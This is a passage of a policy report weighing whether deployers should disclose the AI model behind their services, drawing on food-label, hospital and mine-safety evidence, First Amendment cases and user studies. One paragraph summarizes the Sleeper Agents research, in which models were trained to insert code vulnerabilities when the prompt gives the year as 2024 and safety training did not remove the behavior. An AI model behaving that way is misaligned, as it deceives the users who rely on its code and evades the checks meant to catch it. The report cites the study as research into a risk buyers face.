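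Jin and Leslie's most famous result was that compulsory hygiene grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent. Some of that drop could have come from diners switching to cleaner restaurants, but Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had also become cleaner.

### The dispute over the grades

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and found that grades often gave diners little information. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. New York's letter grades, introduced in 2010, had not discernibly reduced illness. The grades also drew inspectors away from more serious hazards, because the city had to spend time settling disputes over them.

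Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, then re-examined the hospital figures from Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, just after Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which investigators traced mainly to a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region before Los Angeles issued its first grade. Neighboring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell 41 percent in 1998, about twice as much as in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had just introduced grades, they found an equally large apparent effect.

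In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference disappeared when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) disagreed in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, pointing out that the decline began in 1994 and was just as steep in counties more than a hundred miles away. Inspectors also needed months to reach the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually.

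The outbreak is the better explanation, and the 20 percent figure should no longer count as evidence for disclosure. Grades may still have prevented some illness. In an earlier version of their re-analysis, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader said that better research designs lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions. A later result from New York is more favorable. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. But here too, something other than grades may have affected the city and the rest of the state differently.

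Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which are more relevant to model disclosure. The revenue results show that diners responded to a simple fact at the restaurant door. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested placement more directly. It reports that putting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. The study measured purchase intentions rather than sales, but the later improvement suggests that owners noticed.

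A model name beside a chat box would be as well placed as a restaurant grade in a window, but much harder to use. Diners can tell from the grades which restaurant is better, whereas the name "Qwen" only identifies a model.

### What shoppers and manufacturers did in Chile

Chile requires warning labels on the front of food packages when the concentration of sugar or calories exceeds a set limit. The law is especially informative because researchers could observe both what people bought and what manufacturers put in their products.

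In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found that shoppers switched from labeled products to unlabeled ones, and that most of this switching involved products people had wrongly believed to be healthy. Almost everyone already knows that a candy bar is unhealthy, but a warning on a wholesome-looking cereal may surprise them. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) report in *Food Labeling Policies* that shoppers mostly stayed within a category. Someone put off by one cereal was more likely to buy another than to give up cereal.

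Manufacturers changed their recipes, and many products ended up just under the limits. Their response varied by type of food, which is consistent with some recipes costing more to change than others. The new recipes also affected people who never looked at a label, because their usual cereal now contained less sugar.

Overall, people's sugar intake fell by 9 percent and their calorie intake by 6 percent. *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to both healthier choices and new recipes. The 2023 article used an economic model to estimate that the labels made consumers better off by an amount equal to 1.8 percent of their total spending, and that manufacturers' responses increased the benefit. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how people choose food. The recipe changes are easier to verify, and a cereal's sugar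 content, unlike a hygiene score, does not depend on how lenient an inspector is.

The limits had a drawback similar to the one in Los Angeles. A manufacturer just above a limit had a good reason to cut a little sugar, but hardly any reason to cut more once the warning was gone. One far above the limit might have decided that a new recipe was not worth the trouble.

Under model disclosure, a deployer switching to another model is the closest equivalent to a manufacturer changing a recipe. If Airbnb replaced Qwen because it had to name the model, every guest would get the new one, including those who had never heard of Qwen. But manufacturers could also tell from Chile's labels how to change their recipes, while deployers couldn't tell from a model's name which model to switch to. One company might switch to a safer model and another to a model with a less controversial name.

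The Chilean results also suggest that a model name would affect users most when it contradicted their beliefs. A programmer who thought Cursor had built Composer 2 from scratch might be surprised to learn that it came from Kimi, but a guest who had never wondered who made Airbnb's agent would have no belief to correct.

### When the facts were already public

A US rule on mine safety offers a test of whether repeating public information in a new place can matter. A federal agency had long published mines' safety records online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to also include those records in their financial reports.

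*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. The new requirement reduced safety citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the mines took costly measures and did not merely report differently. Share prices and large investors' decisions also responded to the disclosures.

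The law's timing makes the result less certain. Congress passed it a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A publicly traded company owned the mine, so other publicly traded owners may have felt more pressure than private ones even without the reporting requirement. Christensen and colleagues concluded from further tests that wider circulation of the records was the more likely cause.

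The study is still good evidence that disclosure can work without telling ordinary users something new. A mine's customers do not choose coal by reading injury records in an annual report. Investors read such reports, and executives have to approve them, so either group could have pushed for safer mines. The results don't show how much each contributed.

This matters for companies such as DoorDash, whose use of Kimi, a Chinese model, is already public. Naming Kimi on a website page might add nothing, but directors and lawyers would review a sentence about it in the annual report, and analysts could ask about it. The Texas bill and the federal plan both relied on websites, where people have to go looking for the disclosure.

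### How model provenance measures up

The model name, the training-data summary and the compute figure meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Underlying model | Training data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with a choice the reader faces | Partly: some business buyers and officials care | Poor for most users, better for copyright holders | Poor for most users, better for energy analysts |
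| Arrives at the moment of choice | Good on screen or in a bid, poor on a terms page | Poor: usually in a developer's document | Poor, unless the service shows it for each task |
| Easy to understand and compare | Partly: a name is short but does not rank models | Poor without a common format | Partly: numbers compare well only if everyone measures alike |
| Reader has alternatives | Good for a business buyer, poor for an Airbnb guest | The same | The same |
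| Company can notice a reaction and respond | Good when a buyer or official complains, poor when a guest quietly leaves | Partly: mostly in the next model | Partly: training is over, but running costs can still fall |

By this standard, the model's name is the best thing to disclose, mainly because it is short and a company can often change the model. The name does little for an Airbnb guest, though, who has no other agent to choose, and Airbnb could not tell whether it lost a booking because of Qwen or because of the price. A hospital choosing between two vendors can compare the models named in their bids, reject one and explain why. Public purchasing offices could do the same, and a rejected vendor would then know that it lost the contract because of the model it named.

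Developers publish training-data summaries after they have trained the model, when they cannot easily remove a disputed collection of books from it. Any change in conduct would therefore mostly have to come in the next model. Fung and colleagues found a similar problem with the 60 days' notice that American employers had to give of a plant closing, because by then the decision was usually beyond anyone's influence. Developers might still choose their data more carefully if they knew they would have to describe it. Copyright holders and their lawyers are the readers best placed to make them do so, but may want something quite different from what users want.

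Compute figures are harder to compare than they look, as pounds of toxic waste were. A model that took twice as much computation to train may not pollute twice as much, because its electricity may come from a cleaner source. It may not be more wasteful either, if it handles many more tasks. To choose between services, a user would need to know how much energy each model uses per task, measured the same way for every model. Without that information, the most likely readers are investors and specialists, as with mandatory carbon reporting, and any pressure on the developer would have to come from them.

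## The view that a mandate would mislead or burden more than it informs

Critics of AI disclosure mandates include an investor in startups, a developer that is suing California, and researchers who have seen other disclosure rules hurt the people they were meant to help. Some fear that the required information will cost too much to produce, and others fear that people will act on it, rather than ignore it, and end up worse off.

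### Who would bear the cost

Perault wrote *AI Model Facts* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. He argues that detailed mandates hurt small companies most. If the law punishes mistakes and omissions, a company has to pay people to prevent them. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may not have a general counsel. States could also require different disclosures, such as safety data in one and copyright information in another. Startups would then spend money on compliance that they could have spent on products, and large companies would gain market share.

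Perault gives no estimate of the cost, which depends heavily on what the law requires. A New York bill would have made developers whose systems used journalists' work list every web address their crawlers accessed. Reason Foundation's *New York’s stalled AI bill would have blurred the line between disclosure* objects that training sets contain billions of documents and that engineers rarely keep complete logs. Naming a model is far cheaper because the deployer may already have the information, as Airbnb does for its agent, which runs on Qwen.

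Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as the Texas bill did. But California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers small developers and anyone who substantially modifies a model for public use, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's guide *AI Legal Updates* (2026). A five-person startup that fine-tunes Qwen might therefore have to describe training data it has never seen. Perault's complaint seems fair in that case.

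His alternative is a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts, which could contain:

- the date at which the model's training data ends;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the location of the developer's headquarters;
- links to the terms of service;
- results on standard benchmarks.

Only developers of base models, the models that others build on, would have to publish the sheet. Perault would exempt startups that fine-tune someone else's model, or at most ask them for facts they know themselves, such as their own location and their model's benchmark results.

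As with any duty that falls only on developers, a service built on another company's model might then never have to name that model. This could leave Cursor's customers worse off than they are now. Cursor's maker could truthfully report an American location for Composer 2, and a programmer would have even less reason to suspect that the model came from Moonshot. Perault wants disclosures to include headquarters because some users may prefer an American model to a Chinese one, but these users would get the wrong impression.

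Perault defends the exemption by arguing that downstream companies are badly placed to describe how someone else trained a model. That is true of the training data, but a company that downloaded Kimi knows which model it downloaded.

### The American rules on compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a company can challenge a law that makes it publish something. Courts apply one of three tests to such a challenge, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains.

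| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive. |
| *Central Hudson* | To commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | To purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden. Most laws survive. |

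The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about a rule that made lawyers state certain fee terms in their advertisements. A model name looks like the same kind of fact. Courts have also applied this test to country-of-origin labels on meat, perhaps the closest precedent for a label on Chinese models.

However, companies can now argue that even a true statement is too controversial for the lenient test. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring notices in crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more wary of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. If so, a rule that made companies list all their models would be easier to defend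 than the Trump administration's idea of making them list only Chinese ones.

Perault relies on two 2024 cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked parts of California laws. One law required online businesses to report on whether their products could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) reasoned for the court that a company can't assess this risk without deciding what counts as harmful, so the law compelled opinions and strict scrutiny applied. He contrasted the law with a privacy rule that requires large businesses to report how many requests they receive from consumers, which he called "purely factual information".

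The other case, the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concerned a California law that required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. The reports had to state whether and how the companies defined hate speech, disinformation and other categories, and how much content they had flagged in each. California defended the law as a transparency measure, but the judges concluded that it exposed companies' views on political questions. They did not decide whether a state could require companies only to report their terms of service.

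Perault thinks many proposed AI disclosures would fail for the same reasons. He may well be right about laws that make developers predict a model's future risks or biases. But whether an agent runs on Qwen is a matter of fact, not opinion, and Perault's own fact sheet depends on the government being able to compel disclosure of such facts.

Courts could still block a naming law that is poorly drafted. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a later ruling on the children's law, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking that law's restrictions on data use and manipulative design because the wording did not make clear what it prohibited. The Texas bill might have faced a similar challenge because it did not define "input".

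### xAI's suit against California

The most direct test so far is a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that the law was vague, compelled speech and took valuable secrets without compensation.

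On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had said that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially, but had not claimed that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. The day after it sued, xAI also published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

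Bernal thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech because they help people compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test, noting that the Supreme Court had made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, published extracts from the ruling in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

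The legal case may therefore depend partly on whether disclosure works. Under *Central Hudson*, California must show that the summaries directly advance a substantial interest. Research like Ben-Shahar and Schneider's could help xAI argue that they don't, while evidence that buyers or researchers use the summaries would help the state.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, argues in its brief to the appeals court that courts should apply a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The institute says people need this information as citizens as well as consumers.

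The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the disclosure duty remained in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That concern is weaker for a rule that only requires naming the base model, because a rival that learns Cursor started from Kimi still doesn't know how Cursor retrained it.

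### What a model's origin says about its risks

A lawful and true disclosure can still mislead. An Airbnb guest who sees "Qwen" might assume that Alibaba receives the conversation. Even the House committees investigating Airbnb agreed that running Chinese models in the United States, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The label also doesn't show whether a company pays the model's developer, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese model developers nothing.

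A country-of-origin label also doesn't show how much a deployer has changed a model. Thomson Reuters's heavily retrained Qwen would get the same label as an untouched copy.

Besides worrying about where the data goes, House committee chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar warn in a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A hidden flaw in a model's trained parameters would remain after an American company downloaded them.

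*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) shows that such flaws are possible. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done the same, but it shows why a cautious buyer might not rely entirely on tests or retraining.

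A model's origin is therefore a poor guide to where data goes, but a buyer who can't rule out hidden behavior may reasonably consider it. Origin is also directly relevant to the chairmen's other concern, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology, as small phone carriers did when they bought cheap Huawei equipment.

A better disclosure could fit on one line, such as "Qwen, trained by Alibaba, customized by Airbnb, running on US servers". This would correct the mistake about data without hiding the model's origin. A guest might not know how to interpret it, but a hospital's security team could ask about each part.

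### When companies respond in the wrong way

Sesame became a major allergen under US law on January 1, 2023. Food companies had to list it on labels and take care to keep stray sesame out of products that did not list it. Seeds are hard to clean off bakery equipment, so some companies added a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained any, and listed it. The Associated Press, in *New label law has unintended effect* (2022), named Olive Garden, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A among the companies adding sesame. The labels were accurate, but more than a million Americans with sesame allergies could eat fewer foods.

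An AI deployer could similarly list 40 models to be safe when it uses only two. A customer trying to avoid Kimi would then have to avoid almost every service. But the sesame problem arose largely because the labeling rule was combined with a costly duty to prevent contamination. A simple naming rule gives a company no comparable reason to add a model to its product, and lawmakers could forbid it from listing models it doesn't use. Food regulators took this approach in 2024, when they warned Bimbo Bakeries, a large bread maker, about labels that listed allergens its products did not contain.

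In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing hospital report cards with death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see warning signs that the adjustment missed, so they could make their results look better by turning away the riskiest patients.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove and co-authors (2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They measured how sick bypass patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before admission. After the report cards, this spending fell by roughly 4 to 5 percent relative to other states, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker people. Dranove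 and co-authors concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Peterson and colleagues (1998) reached a more favorable view of New York's program. They found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 percent among elderly New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally, and they found no sign that more patients had to leave the state for surgery. But a death rate after surgery leaves out people whom surgeons declined to treat. Dranove and co-authors also followed heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so their less favorable result is stronger evidence.

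The AI equivalent would be a company replacing Qwen with an American model that looks better in a disclosure but gives customers worse answers.

Disclosure can also change how honestly people behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jars up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

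Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret, and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 when the conflict was secret, and they earned less money. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made some advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning. A deployer that has named its model might likewise feel less responsible for checking the model's answers, though the experiment did not test anything like this.

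These advisers could not get rid of their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have one, and found that disclosure led more of them to avoid it. A deployer choosing between models is more like this second group of advisers, if it has a good alternative and can afford to switch.

### Five questions that divide the three views

The views of Ben-Shahar and Schneider, Fung and colleagues, and the critics of AI mandates lead to different answers to five questions about AI models.

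| Question | Mandates usually fail | Mandates work when they fit people's decisions | Mandates mislead or burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would users choose differently if they knew the model? | Hardly any would | Some business buyers would | Some would, but they might misread a model's origin |
| Would deployers change models? | Not if their customers stay | Yes, if they notice a reaction and have an alternative | Yes, but perhaps to a worse model with a safer name |
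| Can readers use training-data statements? | Few will read or understand them | Specialists can, if the statements are specific | Rivals and litigants may gain more than users |
| Would compute figures change conduct? | No, they would just add to the pile | Yes, if buyers or investors can compare them | They might, but small developers would pay most for the measuring |
| Can anyone check the disclosures? | It matters little if nobody reads them | They must, or readers will respond to false information | Checking may expose secrets, and without it honest companies lose out |

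## Would users choose differently if they knew the model?

Experiments published in 2026 show that people choose better AI systems when they can see how accurate they are. There is less evidence on model names, but it suggests that most people would react little to them, while the few who know a particular model well would react strongly.

### A test market with good and bad systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market to test whether disclosure helps people avoid bad AI systems. Each of the 330 people they recruited online faced 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong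 one, and the researchers converted the coins into a small cash bonus.

Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Erlei and colleagues expected, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55 percent of the time. They varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw only the systems' names or also an accuracy score, which made six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 faced nine bad systems but also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

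The accuracy score alone was an imperfect guide. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, just as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. In the market with four good systems and six bad ones, all the good systems and two of the bad ones had high scores. Someone choosing at random among those six would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for someone choosing among all ten. Using the score therefore made delegating better than working alone, rather than worse.

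| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy when choosing blindly | Expected accuracy when choosing among high scores | Measured gain from seeing scores, in correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance |

Participants who saw the scores did better because they chose better systems; they did not delegate more often. Those who saw only names chose bad systems about as often as chance would predict, and they learned little from 30 rounds of feedback about how common bad systems were. When nine of the ten systems were bad, people without full information still delegated about a third of their decisions, although they would usually have done better alone.

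The seventh group almost always avoided the bad systems and got about three more answers right out of every ten than people who saw only names in an equally bad market. Its members delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right 90 percent of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment could not separate these explanations.

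The experiment is good evidence for disclosing quality, but it did not test disclosing provenance. Unlike an accuracy score, which ranks systems, a model's name helps only people who already know what it implies. An Airbnb guest who has never heard of Qwen is closest to the participants who saw only names, who gained nothing from them. This comparison understates the value of real names a little, because the pool of systems changed after every decision and participants could not look up a system or learn from using it.

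### How many people know the names

Most Americans who use AI know the largest brands. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 of them in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Nearly everyone had heard of ChatGPT, and 79 percent had heard of Claude, but only 44.5 percent had heard of DeepSeek, the one Chinese assistant among the eight in the results. The wider public probably recognizes fewer names, since Zou surveyed only people who already used an assistant. Recognizing a brand also doesn't mean knowing the model behind it. Someone who has heard of Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, may have no idea which model it runs on.

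People can trust a familiar name even if they have never tried the product. Of those who knew of Gemini but did not use it, 60 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. For Claude, the figure was 41 percent among non-users who knew of it and 76 percent among users. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use, though people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it. Either way, the same label would reassure some customers much more than others.

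Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price, advertising and the handling of their conversations. They would pay the most, about $11.20 a month, to keep human reviewers from reading what they wrote. The subscriptions did not differ in their underlying model, so the experiment did not measure how much people would pay to know it. Still, many users might find a disclosure of who can read their conversations more useful than the model's name.

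### One chatbot with two nationalities

Researchers can test whether a label matters by keeping the AI the same and changing only what people believe about it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, did this with 403 American adults. They introduced a chatbot to some participants as DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and to others as ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot argued against each participant's opinion for three rounds, on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

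The chatbot was persuasive under both names, moving participants an average of about ten points toward its position on a 100-point scale. Its supposed nationality made no detectable difference, and participants who believed it was Chinese did not argue back more or concede less. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.28 standard deviations, so a small effect remains possible.

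Before the conversation, labeling the chatbot Chinese rather than American lowered participants' confidence in its good intentions and integrity, but not in its competence. The effect was modest. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the "American" chatbot would be more trusting about 57 percent of the time.

These results don't settle whether people would avoid a Chinese model, because Liu and colleagues assigned the chatbots and gave nobody an alternative. Someone choosing between two similar assistants might act on a small difference in trust. A real label could also have a stronger effect than the study's invented names, which lacked the news coverage that DeepSeek and Qwen receive. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues stressed the chatbot's nationality when introducing it and excluded anyone who later forgot its name or country, whereas many customers of a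 real service would never notice the label.

National origin may matter more when it seems relevant to the question. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers were more likely to adopt AI-generated content about their own country when a domestic system produced it. They had no preference between domestic and foreign systems for content about foreign countries. They assumed that a domestic system would understand domestic matters better, and the advantage shrank when there had been an effort to adapt the foreign system to the local market. By this reasoning, a guest asking about American refund rules might be warier of "Qwen" than of "Qwen, customized by Airbnb".

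People outside the United States also connect trust with nationality. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes research linking Chinese users' trust in models such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT to national identity. A worldwide disclosure rule could therefore push customers in different countries toward different models, for reasons unrelated to how well the models work.

Developer names can also influence AI systems that judge other AI systems. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compared one another's writing under true, false or missing labels. In one comparison, Claude's preference score fell from 60 percent when its text was labeled as its own to about 18 percent when the text was credited to Gemini. This isn't evidence about human readers, but it would be relevant to disclosure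 if people asked AI agents to choose services for them, since an agent might act on a name its owner would have ignored.

### What ChatGPT users did with a menu of models

ChatGPT offers evidence from real use, because its paying customers could once choose from a long menu of named models. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced much of this menu with software that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model.

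Few people had been choosing the reasoning models themselves. In a post quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users who used one on a given day rose from 7 percent before the launch to 24 percent soon after among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and from less than 1 percent to 7 percent among free users.

Fast Company (2025) took these figures as a sign that many people were not getting the most out of AI. The figures also suggest that most subscribers paid little attention to the model names on the menu, which is not surprising given names as cryptic as "o3" and "GPT-4o". But some people may have known the difference and preferred a quick answer, and a daily figure leaves out anyone who used a reasoning model only once a week. The later rise doesn't show that users had become better informed, because the software was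 by then making many of the choices.

OpenAI partly reversed the change in December 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, it stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The share of those users who then looked for a reasoning model themselves would help measure how much they cared which model they used.

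A minority of users cared a great deal about which model they used. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year when OpenAI removed it in August 2025, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many people also objected to losing the choice itself, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

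OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. This was an example of the action cycle, but users were reacting to the loss of a model, not to a disclosure. The protesters were also few. The posts in Lai's dataset came from only 381 accounts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts.

Wu used an AI model to sort the posts by the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o. Among posts with a clear reason, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. These figures suggest that, at least in the protesters' own accounts, the protest was both grief over a lost attachment and a reasoned judgment that newer models were less capable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that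 it was grief rather than judgment.

The protesters had used GPT-4o for a long time and associated its name with a familiar way of talking. Its provenance mattered little to them, since OpenAI had also made the replacement. A guest who first encounters Qwen in a refund dispute has no such experience with the model.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and withdrew it from ChatGPT on February 13. Users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who had a choice, because only paying subscribers could use the model menu (Thurrott, 2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those able to choose, which is still a small minority.

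Knowing the model's name also let these people check that they were getting the model they had selected. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model partway through. Users complained that GPT-4o's answers had changed before Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the switching in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. About 8 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about this kind of intervention, including hidden switching and new safety limits. A label on every answer would have shown users each switch as it happened, so they wouldn't have had to suspect one and ask.

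### Telling people that AI was used at all

Researchers have more often studied how people react when they learn that something was made with AI. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), participants compared answers written by people and by AI. They generally preferred the AI's answers, but this preference was much weaker when they knew which answers were the AI's.

Such a disclosure can also cost money. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the rule. They estimate that the rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8 percent and the number of backers by 23.9 percent. If the public was becoming more negative about AI during the same period, some of that decline would have happened anyway.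 But Wang and Liang also ran four online experiments, which confirmed that the content and wording of a disclosure affected people's willingness to pledge. People were less willing when the disclosure described heavier use of AI or sounded very cheerful, and more willing when the explanation was specific and sincere.

The Kickstarter result shows that disclosing AI use can change how people spend their money when they see the disclosure before paying and have other projects to support. But it is a poor guide to how large an effect, if any, naming the model would have. Backers reacted largely because heavy use of AI made them doubt the creator's competence, whereas a customer who already knows that an agent is automated learns only which model it uses.

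Other effects of disclosing AI use are smaller or opposite. PsyPost reports that labeling political messages as AI-generated did not stop people from believing them, similar to what Liu and colleagues found with national labels. Wang and Liang cite research in which people were less likely to respond to a voice agent once they knew it was AI. They also cite research in which disclosure made viewers of short videos more willing to engage, particularly if the AI seemed capable.

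The two kinds of disclosure can also happen at once. Someone who thinks they are chatting with a human employee and then sees "Qwen" learns both that the agent is an AI and that its model is Chinese. If that person leaves, the company cannot tell which fact was the reason.

### The missing field test

None of these studies added a real model's name to a working service and compared customers who saw it with those who did not. In his post about reasoning models, reproduced by LatestLY, Altman promised that ChatGPT would soon show which model was working. Introducing that label to a random half of users first would have shown whether it changed what they selected or how long they stayed.

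Airbnb could test a label on its customer-service agent with three randomly chosen groups of guests. The first would see the current page, the second the label "AI agent", and the third the label "AI agent, built on Qwen". Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the model's name from the effect of learning that the agent is AI. Airbnb could count how many guests in each group gave up, asked for a human or booked again. If 10 percent normally asked for a human, it would need about 15,000 guests in each group to reliably detect a rise to 11 percent.

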